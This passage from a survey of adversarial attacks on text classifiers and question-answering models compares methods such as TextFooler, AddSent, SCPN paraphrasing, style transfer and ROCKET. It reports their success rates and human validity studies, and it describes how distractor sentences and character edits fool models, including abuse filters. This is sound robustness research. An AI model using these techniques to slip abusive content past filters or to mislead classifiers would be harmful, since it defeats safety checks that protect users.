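Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the method mainly for swapping characters, and it did that well. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the model reclassify a news item from "World" to "Sci/Tech". Swapping words worked much less well. With strict constraints and at most two swaps, they found adversarial examples for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly. One example changed "good" to "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The new word is more strongly positive, but the review is still negative.

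### Changing one part at a time

When attacks are built from separate parts, researchers can change one part and keep the rest fixed. Morris and colleagues did this to compare TextFooler's search method with genetic search, using 1,000 MR reviews and a fine-tuned BERT. They repeated the test under stricter constraints, which allowed no new grammatical errors and raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9.

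| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy, ranked | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | Greedy, ranked | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Tightening the constraints cut the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, while changing the search method changed it by at most four. The 1.4-point gap under the stricter constraints is about a dozen reviews, which is weak evidence that either search is better. The genetic search probably needed more queries under those constraints because it usually failed, and a failed search runs through all its generations. The greedy search needed fewer because fewer candidates passed the tests.

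Yoo and colleagues extended the comparison to more search methods and three sources of synonyms. These are their results against BERT on MR, with queries per success in brackets:

| Search | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by deletion (TextFooler) | 17.0% (29) | 54.0% (40) | 53.6% (59) |
| Ranked as in PWWS | 21.0% (41) | 58.2% (71) | 73.6% (205) |
| Greedy, reconsidering every word | 20.6% (35) | 59.4% (69) | 78.6% (214) |
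| Beam search, keeping eight texts | 21.8% (175) | 65.8% (303) | 81.2% (632) |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8% (516) | 65.6% (1,063) | 80.0% (1,670) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 65.4% (2,078) | 82.4% (2,039) |

The choice of search method mattered little with embeddings, where few candidates passed the constraints, but made a difference of almost 30 points with HowNet. The source of synonyms mattered even more, partly because only the embedding version's constraints included a minimum similarity between words.

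The results also suggest that the genetic attack succeeds because it searches more widely than TextFooler, rather than because it uses evolution. Beam search does about as well. Across 15 combinations of model, test set and synonym source, the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search in only one, and it used more queries in 11. Particle swarm beat beam search by 1.2 points on average but typically needed about six times as many queries. PWWS's ranking did slightly worse than the full greedy search on average and used more queries in eight of the 15 cases.

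Based on these results, Yoo and colleagues advise ranking words only when texts are long or queries are scarce. For reviews, the ranked searches do better when the attacker can make only a few queries, but greedy and beam search overtake them as the query limit rises. For SNLI's eight-word sentences, ranking uses more queries than it saves. With embeddings, the ranked search needed 22 queries per success against BERT, while the full greedy search needed only seven.

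Beam search also changes fewer words. On Yelp, again with embeddings, it changed 3.2% of the words in an average review, compared with 6.9% for the deletion ranking. Access to the model's gradients was of little use for ranking, since deletion or masking did at least as well as gradients in 12 of the 15 cases.

### Default settings

The recipes keep the original papers' settings where they can, so their definitions of an acceptable text differ widely. BAE's recipe requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.936 between the original and altered sentences. BERT-Attack's accepts anything above 0.2, and those for PWWS and SememePSO don't compare the sentences at all. If someone runs all four with the default settings, the one with the highest success rate may simply have the loosest rules. TextAttack's project page warns against comparing recipes "out of the box" for this reason, and recommends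 setting the limits by what human readers accept.

TextAttack also changed some of the attacks' original settings. It uses a similarity threshold of 0.936 for BAE, where Garg and Ramakrishnan used 0.8. Morris and colleagues tested a faster version of the genetic attack with a stricter check on whether each new word fits its context. Its success rate against a recurrent network on IMDB was 73.0%, compared with the 97% that Alzantot and colleagues had reported, though it changed far fewer words. TextAttack's version of SememePSO combines three sets of synonyms that Zang and colleagues had kept separate, and its success rate against BERT on SNLI rose from 78.9% to 91.8%.

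Even the same attack can give very different results in different evaluations. Against a fine-tuned BERT on AG's News, TextFooler succeeded 86.7% of the time in Jin and colleagues' tests, 79.5% in TextAttack's re-run and 56.1% in the comparison with CLARE.

### OpenAttack, and both libraries in use

OpenAttack launched with 15 attacks. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) lists three advantages over TextAttack: attacks that rewrite whole sentences, support for Chinese as well as English, and the ability to run several processes at once. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) calls TextAttack's design more rigorous and OpenAttack's more flexible. Dividing attacks strictly into parts makes controlled comparisons easy, but it works better for attacks that make a series of small edits than for those that write a new sentence in a single step.

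TextAttack now supports Chinese and can spread an attack over several graphics processors, which narrows two of these differences. But it still has no recipe that rewrites whole sentences.

TextAttack's developers released version 0.3.11 in August 2026 and still label the library "alpha". It now has 21 recipes, up from 16. The additions include CLARE and the invisible-character attack from *Bad Characters*, but the newest dates from 2023. The library came with 82 pretrained models as of October 2020, and it can load others from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users can also connect any model that returns scores or text. A separate tool for large language models makes altered versions of a prompt and collects the answers, but it doesn't search for a version that makes the model err.

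Researchers still use both libraries. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* describes a contest entry whose team chose candidate methods from both after preliminary tests. The contest scored attacks on changing a classifier's prediction while keeping the text similar. Other groups have built separate tools for tasks that the two libraries don't cover well, including SeqAttack for finding names in text and RobustQA for question answering, both of which support only English. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* presents a tool for Tibetan, which has far fewer of the models and datasets that these attacks depend on.

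## Attacks that add or rewrite whole sentences

Sentence-level attacks add a new sentence to the text or rewrite an existing one. They can keep the text grammatical more easily than word substitution can, and they can avoid the synonyms that don't fit the context, which TextFooler often produces. However, changes in meaning are harder to detect.

The three best-known designs date from 2017 to 2021, and their inventors tested them on models of the BERT generation or older.

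### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph. They used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Their attack, AddSent, adds one sentence to the end of the paragraph and changes nothing else. The new sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

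AddSent exploits the opposite weakness from TextFooler. TextFooler's synonym swaps shouldn't change the answer, so a model that changes its answer is too sensitive. AddSent's sentence differs from the question in details that matter, such as a name or a date, and a model that overlooks the difference isn't sensitive enough. Jia and Liang call this overstability.

The attack builds its sentence in four steps:

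1. **Alter the question.** Replace nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and replace names and numbers with nearby words in the GloVe embeddings. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If no word changes, the attack gives up.
2. **Make up an answer.** Sort the correct answer into one of 26 types, each of which has a fake answer chosen by hand. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
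3. **Form a statement.** Combine the altered question and the fake answer, using about 50 handwritten grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Have people correct it.** Five crowd workers each edit the sentence separately. Three others then reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

The attack runs the target model on each surviving version (at most five) and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. The example stays valid mainly because of step 1, since a statement about NBC's foreign distribution can't contradict a fact about ABC's domestic distribution.

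In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph contains the answer, John Elway. After the attack added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, the model answered "Jeff Dean".

Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on 1,000 questions. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The last column gives scores for a variant that adds one of the approved sentences, chosen at random, without querying the model.

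| | Original | AddSent | Random approved sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 16 models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| Best model before the attack | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| Best model under attack | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

About three quarters of the average fall in score remains when the attacker makes no queries to the model, so the fall comes mainly from how the sentences are built. The human score under AddSent is misleadingly low because the attack keeps the worst result from up to five versions, so a careless slip on any one of them counts. With a single randomly chosen sentence, the human score fell by only 3.4 points. When people made new mistakes under AddSent, they took the answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

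Jia and Liang also checked 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model. Seven had minor grammatical errors, and only one could be read as answering the question. This high quality depends partly on the crowd workers, and using them makes AddSent slower and more expensive than a fully automatic attack.

The same model appears to have relied largely on matching words. Of the questions it still answered correctly under attack, 41.5% shared an exact run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. It also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves little overlap between the question and the distractor.

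A second attack, AddAny, does not require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and replaces them one at a time with whichever candidates most reduce the model's expected score. This can take thousands of queries per question and produces gibberish, but it cut the average score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7, while AddSent cut it to 31.3. The gibberish transfers poorly to other models. Word sequences built against one model lowered another model's score only to 58.4, while AddSent's sentences for the first model lowered the second model's score to 32.7.

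Training on distractors gave one model little protection against distractors unlike those it had seen. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after Jia and Liang added uncorrected distractors to its training data. But when they changed the list of fake answers and put the distractor at the start of the paragraph, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid a few familiar fake answers.

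*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports a smaller but still substantial effect on a newer model, ELECTRA-base, a 2020 model about the size of BERT. After fine-tuning, it gave exactly the right answer to 85.5% of ordinary SQuAD questions and 68.9% of AddSent questions. Retraining on a mixture with about 20% AddSent examples raised the AddSent figure to 88.4%. But this test used the same kind of distractor as the training, and Jia and Liang's retrained model had also looked robust under that condition. One of the training mixtures also contained 10,570 ordinary questions, exactly as many as SQuAD's development set, which the paper used for testing. If these were the same questions, part of the improvement is memorization.

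Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attribute only 20.7% of a smaller ELECTRA model's errors on AddSent to choosing the distractor, while 30.6% were partly correct answers, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos".

Distractors can also affect prompted models. In *Locations of Characters in Narratives* (2025), adding the same sentence, "John went into the kitchen", after each story made the language model T0++ worse at identifying where the characters were. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) instead uses a tree search to find distractions for large language models.

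### Rewriting a sentence to a template

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, SCPN, to rewrite a sentence in a chosen grammatical form. Training such a network requires millions of sentence pairs with the same meaning but different structures, and no large public collection of such pairs existed.

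SCPN learned from paraphrase pairs made by back-translation. A translation model took a large collection of English sentences with Czech translations and turned the Czech back into English. This gave a second English version of each sentence, and more than 50 million pairs in all. A parser then worked out the grammatical structure of both versions. In training, SCPN received one version and the structure of the other, and learned to produce the second version.

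A full grammatical structure is awkward to write out by hand, so the attacker supplies only its top two levels, called a template. For "She drove home", the template describes a sentence made up of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full structure, which SCPN then follows.

Iyyer and colleagues collected the 20 most frequent templates in their data and drew 10 at random for the attack. They discarded paraphrases that shared too few word sequences with the original or had a sentence similarity below 0.7. The attack then runs the target model on the remaining paraphrases, without any further search.

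One successful rewrite turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Other rewrites lost part of the content. One review began by calling a film "moody, heartbreaking", and its rewrite dropped both words and replaced the film with "he". Some templates don't suit the sentence at all, as when "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" became "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

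Iyyer and colleagues tested their attack on recurrent networks, using SST (sentences from film reviews) and SICK (short sentence pairs for NLI). They counted a sentence as "broken" if the model classified the original correctly but misclassified at least one paraphrase. For comparison, they also took the ten most likely outputs of ordinary back-translation, with no template.

| Test set | Method | Sentences broken | Adversarial examples that kept their label |
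|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

The first percentage is a share of all sentences, including those the model already misclassified before the attack. Attack success rate usually counts only sentences the model first classified correctly. The SST model's accuracy was about 83%, so SCPN's success rate by that measure was roughly 50%. SCPN produced valid adversarial examples for perhaps 32% of all SST sentences, and back-translation for 14%.

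SCPN's advantage comes from the variety of its paraphrases rather than their quality. In a separate test on 100 sentences, crowd workers rated 62% of its outputs as grammatical paraphrases, 19% as ungrammatical paraphrases and 18% as not paraphrases. Back-translation did about equally well, but it tends to keep the original structure and change only a few words. SCPN changes the structure more, though only about half of its outputs matched the requested template exactly.

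Training on SCPN's paraphrases reduced the share of broken sentences from 41.8% to 31.4% on SST and from 33.8% to 19.8% on SICK, without lowering ordinary accuracy. As Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge, the result only shows robustness to the same templates.

### Changing the style

In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) rewrite a text in another style. They use an existing system called STRAP, which builds on GPT-2, an early text-generating model. STRAP first paraphrases sentences from many styles into plain wording. For each style, it then trains a separate model to turn the plain versions back into the originals. The model trained on the Bible, for example, can then rewrite a new sentence in biblical style.

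The attack works as follows:

1. Rewrite the original text in five styles: Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics.
2. Run the target model on each version.
3. If any version changes the model's answer, keep the one most similar to the original and stop.
4. Otherwise, generate new versions with a different random seed, up to a limit of 50 queries.

Qi and colleagues tested rewritten sentences against BERT and two smaller related models. One example started from a review that called a film an "eye-opener" for anyone unfamiliar with Pentecostal practices and "hell houses". Of its five rewritten versions, only the one in the style of a tweet changed the target model's answer from positive to negative. That version began "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea about pentacostal practices". Qi and colleagues say that it preserves the meaning, and it does keep the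 sentiment. But all five versions lost the word "houses", so most of them describe hell itself as a "theatrical phenomenon".

These are the success rates against BERT, with the same limit of 50 queries for both attacks:

| Task | Style transfer | SCPN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.5% | 52.8% |
| Hate speech | 51.3% | 6.6% |
| News topics (AG's News) | 58.4% | 33.0% |

On SST-2, a grammar checker found an average of 1.15 errors per style-transfer example and 3.20 per SCPN example. Both attacks did worst on hate speech, perhaps because a few abusive words are enough to identify it and are hard to paraphrase.

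The high success rate on sentiment is much less impressive when invalid examples are excluded. Three people judged each of 200 examples per attack, and by majority vote only 49.5% of the style-transfer examples kept the original sentiment. If that share holds for the attack on BERT, the valid success rate was about 45%. For SCPN, 43% of examples were valid, and for an older attack that perturbs a numerical representation of the sentence, only 3% were. Qi and colleagues chose STRAP partly because they expected it to leave sentiment unchanged, but their own evaluation doesn't support that expectation. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raises the same concern about attacks that use style to plant a hidden trigger in a model's training data.

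SCPN's validity was 77% on SST in one study and 43% on SST-2 in the other. The studies used different target models and asked their raters different questions, but part of the gap may come from selection. Suppose ten out of 100 paraphrases reverse the sentiment. A perfect classifier would change its answer only on those ten, so every successful attack on it would be invalid. The better the target model, and the more paraphrases an attacker tries, the more the search tends to pick out bad paraphrases rather than mistakes by the model.

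### Rules that work on many inputs

A paraphrase that fools a model once may point to a more general weakness. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, turn such paraphrases into search-and-replace rules. They generate the paraphrases by translating a sentence into Portuguese and French and back, and score each one by

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

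Here P(x′|x) is the probability that the round trip turns x into x′, and P(x|x) is the probability that it returns the original sentence. Dividing by P(x|x) makes the scores of different sentences comparable.

The method extracts the words that changed, sometimes with a neighbouring word or part of speech, as a candidate rule. It keeps rules that preserve the meaning at least 90% of the time, then repeatedly adds the rule that causes the most new errors. Replacing "What is" with "What's" made a question-answering model fail on 2% of the questions it had answered correctly, and adding a second question mark did so on 3%. For a model that answers questions about pictures, replacing "color" with "colour" had the same effect on 2.2% of questions.

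The similarity score is sometimes wrong here too. Ribeiro and colleagues report that experts who reviewed 20 rules for each task accepted an average of 17.3 for sentiment but only 8.7 for questions about pictures. People produced a valid adversarial example for 45% of the picture questions when they chose from the method's five best candidates, but for only 34% when they wrote their own. The method alone produced one for 36%.

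Because the rules are explicit, they are easy to use to repair a model. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the picture model on examples made with four accepted rules. Its error rate on questions altered by those rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions changed little.

### Inserting phrases

*AdvExpander* describes an attack that keeps all the original words and inserts phrases between them. A parser finds places where a phrase can take a modifier, and a neural network proposes the wording. For example, "most people" might become "most people whom I interviewed". If the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing and the correct answer is yes, the attack adds the same modifier to both so that the insertion doesn't create a difference between them.

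The attack cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 90.7% to 27.2%, while TextFooler cut it to 4.4% in the same test. However, the attack's examples were more often valid. On pairs of questions, human labels matched the original answer for 80.0% of its examples, compared with 71.5% of TextFooler's and 85.0% of unaltered pairs.

Defences against word substitution gave little protection against AdvExpander. Training an NLI model on TextFooler's examples raised its accuracy under AdvExpander only from 23.8% to 24.1%, and training on AdvExpander's examples helped equally little against TextFooler. A film-review classifier with a mathematical guarantee against certain word swaps had an accuracy of 6.6% under AdvExpander, lower than the 10.9% of an ordinary network.

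### Comparing rewrites with word substitution

TextFooler compares each word with its proposed replacement, so it can reject a bad synonym before adding it to the sentence. When an attack rewrites the whole sentence, there are no such word pairs to check. The share of words changed is also a poor measure of quality, since a faithful paraphrase may change almost all of them. The attacker has to rely on a similarity score for the whole sentence, which can miss the loss of a decisive detail. Qi and colleagues use similarity only to choose among successful rewrites and do not require a minimum score.

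Most rewriting attacks also search less efficiently than word-level attacks, because they start again with each new paraphrase. A word-level attack can keep a change that lowers the model's confidence and build on it.

This may partly explain the results in *destroR*, which tests rewriting attacks on Bangla sentiment classifiers without using a large language model. Bangla lacks many of the dictionaries that English attacks depend on, so the attacks use BanglaT5, a smaller model trained on Bangla, to paraphrase each text or translate it into English and back. The word-substitution attacks TextFooler and BAE were more effective than the rewriting attacks, and BAE's success rate reached 54.2%. But each rewriting attack makes only one new version of a text and stops if the label stays the same, whereas TextFooler and BAE can try many candidates.

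Many researchers now use large language models to rewrite text. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) prompts a general-purpose language model for paraphrases and changes of style, but still uses a dedicated translation model for back-translation through German.

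## Human readers check the machine-made examples

Automated attacks use computed scores to judge whether an altered text keeps its meaning, and few of their inventors checked those scores with many human readers. Of the 15 attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, eight had fewer than ten people rate their output, and three had none. Larger studies since 2020, most of them on attacks against models of the BERT generation, have found far more faults.

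### Meaning, grammar and suspicion

Morris and colleagues checked examples that TextFooler had generated against BERT and examples that the genetic attack had generated against an older recurrent network. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and test set, and collected ten ratings of each from paid crowd workers. The workers saw the original and altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

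Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average rating of 4, which means "agree". TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. TextFooler may have done better because it also compares whole sentences. The workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common rating.

The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328, and errors like "a grates" rose from 20 to 294.

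In a separate test, workers saw equal numbers of original film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler, mixed together, and guessed which were which. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They labeled 57% of the altered reviews as altered, but also 18.6% of the originals.

### TFAdjusted: TextFooler with stricter rules

The stricter constraints in Morris and colleagues' comparison of search methods came from TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with limits based on human ratings:

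- **Word similarity:** The cosine between a word and its replacement must be at least 0.9, which is an angle of about 26 degrees. The limit came from asking workers whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning.
- **Sentence similarity:** The altered text must score at least 0.98 against the original, using a BERT-based encoder. Workers rated 100 examples at each of five limits from 0.95 to 0.99, and at 0.98 they agreed on average that the meaning had survived.
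- **Grammar:** LanguageTool must find no new errors.

The examples improved, with ratings for meaning rising to 4.06 on IMDB and 4.18 on MR, though Yelp fell just short of 4 at 3.94. Workers could tell altered reviews from originals only 58.8% of the time. But the attack now rarely succeeded. The last three columns show its success rate against BERT with one of the three rules removed.

| Test set | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word rule | No sentence rule | No grammar rule |
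|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The word rule blocks the most attacks. Without it, the attack did slightly better on IMDB than TextFooler itself, even with the strict sentence rule, probably because changing one word barely affects the similarity score of a 215-word review. The grammar rule made little difference, perhaps because such close synonyms seldom break the grammar. The comparison doesn't show how many of the blocked examples were bad, and Morris and colleagues report no human ratings for the versions with a rule removed.

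"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" concludes that BERT is fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. But TFAdjusted's strict rules probably reject some good examples as well as bad ones. In a random sample of ten film reviews, TFAdjusted failed on eight that TextFooler had flipped. One of TextFooler's changes, "clever smithereens" for "clever bits", deserved rejection, and TFAdjusted found "clever traits" instead. But TFAdjusted found no adversarial example for a review in which TextFooler had changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which most readers would probably accept. Its success rates may therefore understate how often a valid adversarial example exists.

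Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, also object to strict constraints. They found that under the constraints in TextAttack's benchmarks, elaborate searches did no better than trying near neighbours, and concluded that the constraints are "too strict" for meaningful research on attacks. That is a problem for comparing search methods, but it doesn't make examples produced under looser constraints valid.

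### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues carried out a much larger study in 2023. They used TextAttack to run nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes (the source of MR). They recruited 378 adults, about half through a paid survey site and the rest through universities and social networks.

Each participant first saw five original and five altered texts, one at a time in random order. For each text, they chose a sentiment label and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared four more altered texts with their originals and rated how well each one kept the meaning, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

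| Attack | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov (greedy synonym search) | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
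| IGA (another genetic attack) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All nine | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

The readers also mislabelled 11.2% of the original texts, so not every mistake on an altered text means that the attack changed its sentiment. Suppose a share v of the altered texts are valid, meaning they keep their original sentiment, while the rest have the opposite sentiment, and readers make mistakes as often as they do on the originals. The share of labels that match the original sentiment should then be 0.888v + 0.112(1 − v). On these assumptions, about 78% of all the altered texts are valid. The share is 96% for TextFooler but only 57% for BAE and CLARE.

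BAE and CLARE take replacement words from a masked language model, and these results show that such words often change the sentiment. CLARE had beaten TextFooler by 23 percentage points on news topics, but on reviews, readers' labels for its examples matched the original sentiment little more often than random guessing between two labels would. Readers also suspected alteration less often in BAE's and CLARE's examples than in TextFooler's, so fluent wording doesn't guarantee that the sentiment has survived.

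Changing more words made texts look more suspicious, less clear and further from the original meaning, but had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the correct label. This makes sense for reviews, where changing a single adjective can reverse the sentiment, so which words change matters more than how many. Limiting the share of words changed therefore helps an attack look natural but does little to ensure that the original label still applies.

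The sample had a larger share of heavily altered texts than the attacks normally produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts to cover changes of up to 40% of the words. In the first part of the survey, 78% of the judgements of TextFooler's texts were for texts with more than 20% of the words changed. TextFooler typically changes about 17% of the words in a short film review, so its usual output probably looks suspicious less often than the 61.5% in the table. The two genetic attacks never change more than 20%, which gave them an advantage when readers judged whether texts looked suspicious.

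Readers thought that a computer had altered 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear. The results for grammar are harder to believe. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers noticed fewer errors in texts with more changes, and that texts with errors looked more human. The survey question was whether the text "respects" grammar rules, so the researchers may have counted "yes" answers as reports of errors, which would explain both results.

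### What AdvGLUE discarded

AdvGLUE is a robustness benchmark made from adversarial versions of GLUE, a widely used set of language tests. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) drew on 14 methods for making adversarial text and filtered the output of eight automated attacks. About 90% of that output was discarded, and the paper states that these examples had either changed in meaning or misled human readers. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* repeats this claim, but the filtering details don't support it.

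The attacks targeted BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and an example first had to fool all three. For word-level attacks, a second filter removed examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Five crowd workers then labeled each remaining example, which was kept only if at least four of them chose the original label.

These are the shares removed at each stage on SST-2, the sentiment task. TextBugger, the last attack, makes typos such as "fo01ish".

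| Attack | Failed to fool all three models | Changed too many words | Failed the human check | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 63.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 9.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 66.9% | 12.0% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| SememePSO | 58.9% | 14.7% | 17.2% | 9.3% |
| TextBugger | 64.9% | 22.4% | 2.8% | 10.0% |

Most of the discarded examples never reached a human reader. An example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be valid. Human readers rejected 63% of the TextFooler examples they saw and 22% of the TextBugger examples. The average rejection rate across five word-level attacks ranged from 53% on SST-2 to 71% on MultiNLI.

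Even these rates probably overstate how often the attacks produce invalid text. Individual workers correctly labelled 89.2% of ordinary SST-2 sentences and 80.4% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs. If their mistakes were independent, about 9% of those sentences and 25% of those pairs would fail the same check. The first filter may also have raised the share of invalid examples, because a review whose sentiment has reversed should change every good model's answer.

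### Why the studies disagree about TextFooler

TextFooler does well in some of these studies and poorly in others, largely because the studies asked readers different questions. "Clever smithereens" still sounds like praise, so the label is still correct, but the phrase is odd enough to look altered. In another review, TextFooler changed "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough", which doesn't look suspicious but turns praise into criticism.

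For *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews. Readers rated each review from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The table compares the results for TextFooler, including the first evaluation by Jin and colleagues.

| What readers judged | Study | TextFooler's examples | Original texts |
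|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Jin and colleagues, MR | 92% same as original | – |
| Label | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 85.9% correct | 88.8% correct |
| Label, with four of five readers agreeing | Wang and colleagues, SST-2 | 37% passed | – |
| Meaning | Morris and colleagues | 3.28 out of 5 | – |
| Meaning | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 2.47 out of 4 | – |
| Altered or not | Morris and colleagues | 57% judged altered | 18.6% judged altered |
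| Altered or not | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 61.5% judged altered | 21.4% judged altered |
| Suspicion, from 1 to 5 | Tonni and colleagues | 2.24 | 2.05 |

Studies that asked similar questions mostly got similar answers. Both ratings for meaning are near the middle of their scales, and the results of the two yes-or-no tests of suspicion differ by less than five points. AdvGLUE's figure is low because of its stricter standard and its selection of examples.

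The two studies do conflict on which attacks look more suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues found BAE's texts less suspicious than TextFooler's, but Tonni and colleagues found the reverse, with averages of 2.68 for BAE and 2.24 for TextFooler. Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why. The unusually large changes in the earlier sample may be part of the reason.

Suspicion also depends on how researchers count it and on what readers expect. The readers caught 27% of the altered texts if only ratings of 4 and 5 count as "altered". Counting every rating above 1 raises that to 71%, but also flags 61% of the originals. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told readers that most of the texts were altered. The average rating for originals then rose from 2.05 to 2.42, almost as suspicious as altered texts had looked without the warning. People browsing reviews online get no warning, and may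 notice less than the participants in any of these studies.

### Which attackers need natural text

Chen and colleagues argue that much of this scrutiny is irrelevant to security. Their main example is someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter. The message has to fool the filter and still be abusive, and the attacker has to find it without making hundreds of queries. These requirements matter more than whether the message looks altered.

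The ROCKET attack adds distracting words and inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters at random. It needs no language model or dictionary of synonyms, and it uses only the filter's decision. On a collection of offensive tweets, it fooled a BERT filter 72.4% of the time with 18.5 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time with 78. Human raters scored how well the abusive meaning survived, up to a maximum of 2. ROCKET scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. ROCKET preserved the meaning better because it didn't have to produce natural text, and readers can easily understand a message with a stray space or typo.

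Spammers fit the argument less well. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. ROCKET also rarely got past the spam classifiers, succeeding on 1.1% of messages in one collection and 6.5% in another. Tonni and colleagues add fake reviews and phishing emails, which have to convince the people who read them. Security training often teaches people to look for errors in suspicious emails, so awkward wording can defeat the attacker's purpose.

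Nearly all these attackers therefore need valid examples, and so does a robustness test. Natural wording matters if the test should represent what ordinary users write, or if the attacker has to deceive a reader. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* recommends that security papers settle such questions by describing a realistic attacker and at least one real system.

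### Human checks in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers vary widely in how they check their examples. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which presents an attack that makes no queries to its target, used only four human evaluators, but they judged the label, meaning and naturalness separately, so none was treated as evidence of another.

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) describes a larger check. The attack rewrites false statements so that they seem truthful to human judges or to a classifier. In the study, 244 people rated how realistic each statement was, given a summary of the event it described. They rated the rewrites and the originals as equally realistic. This suggests that the rewrites stayed close to the summaries, though they could still have changed some details.

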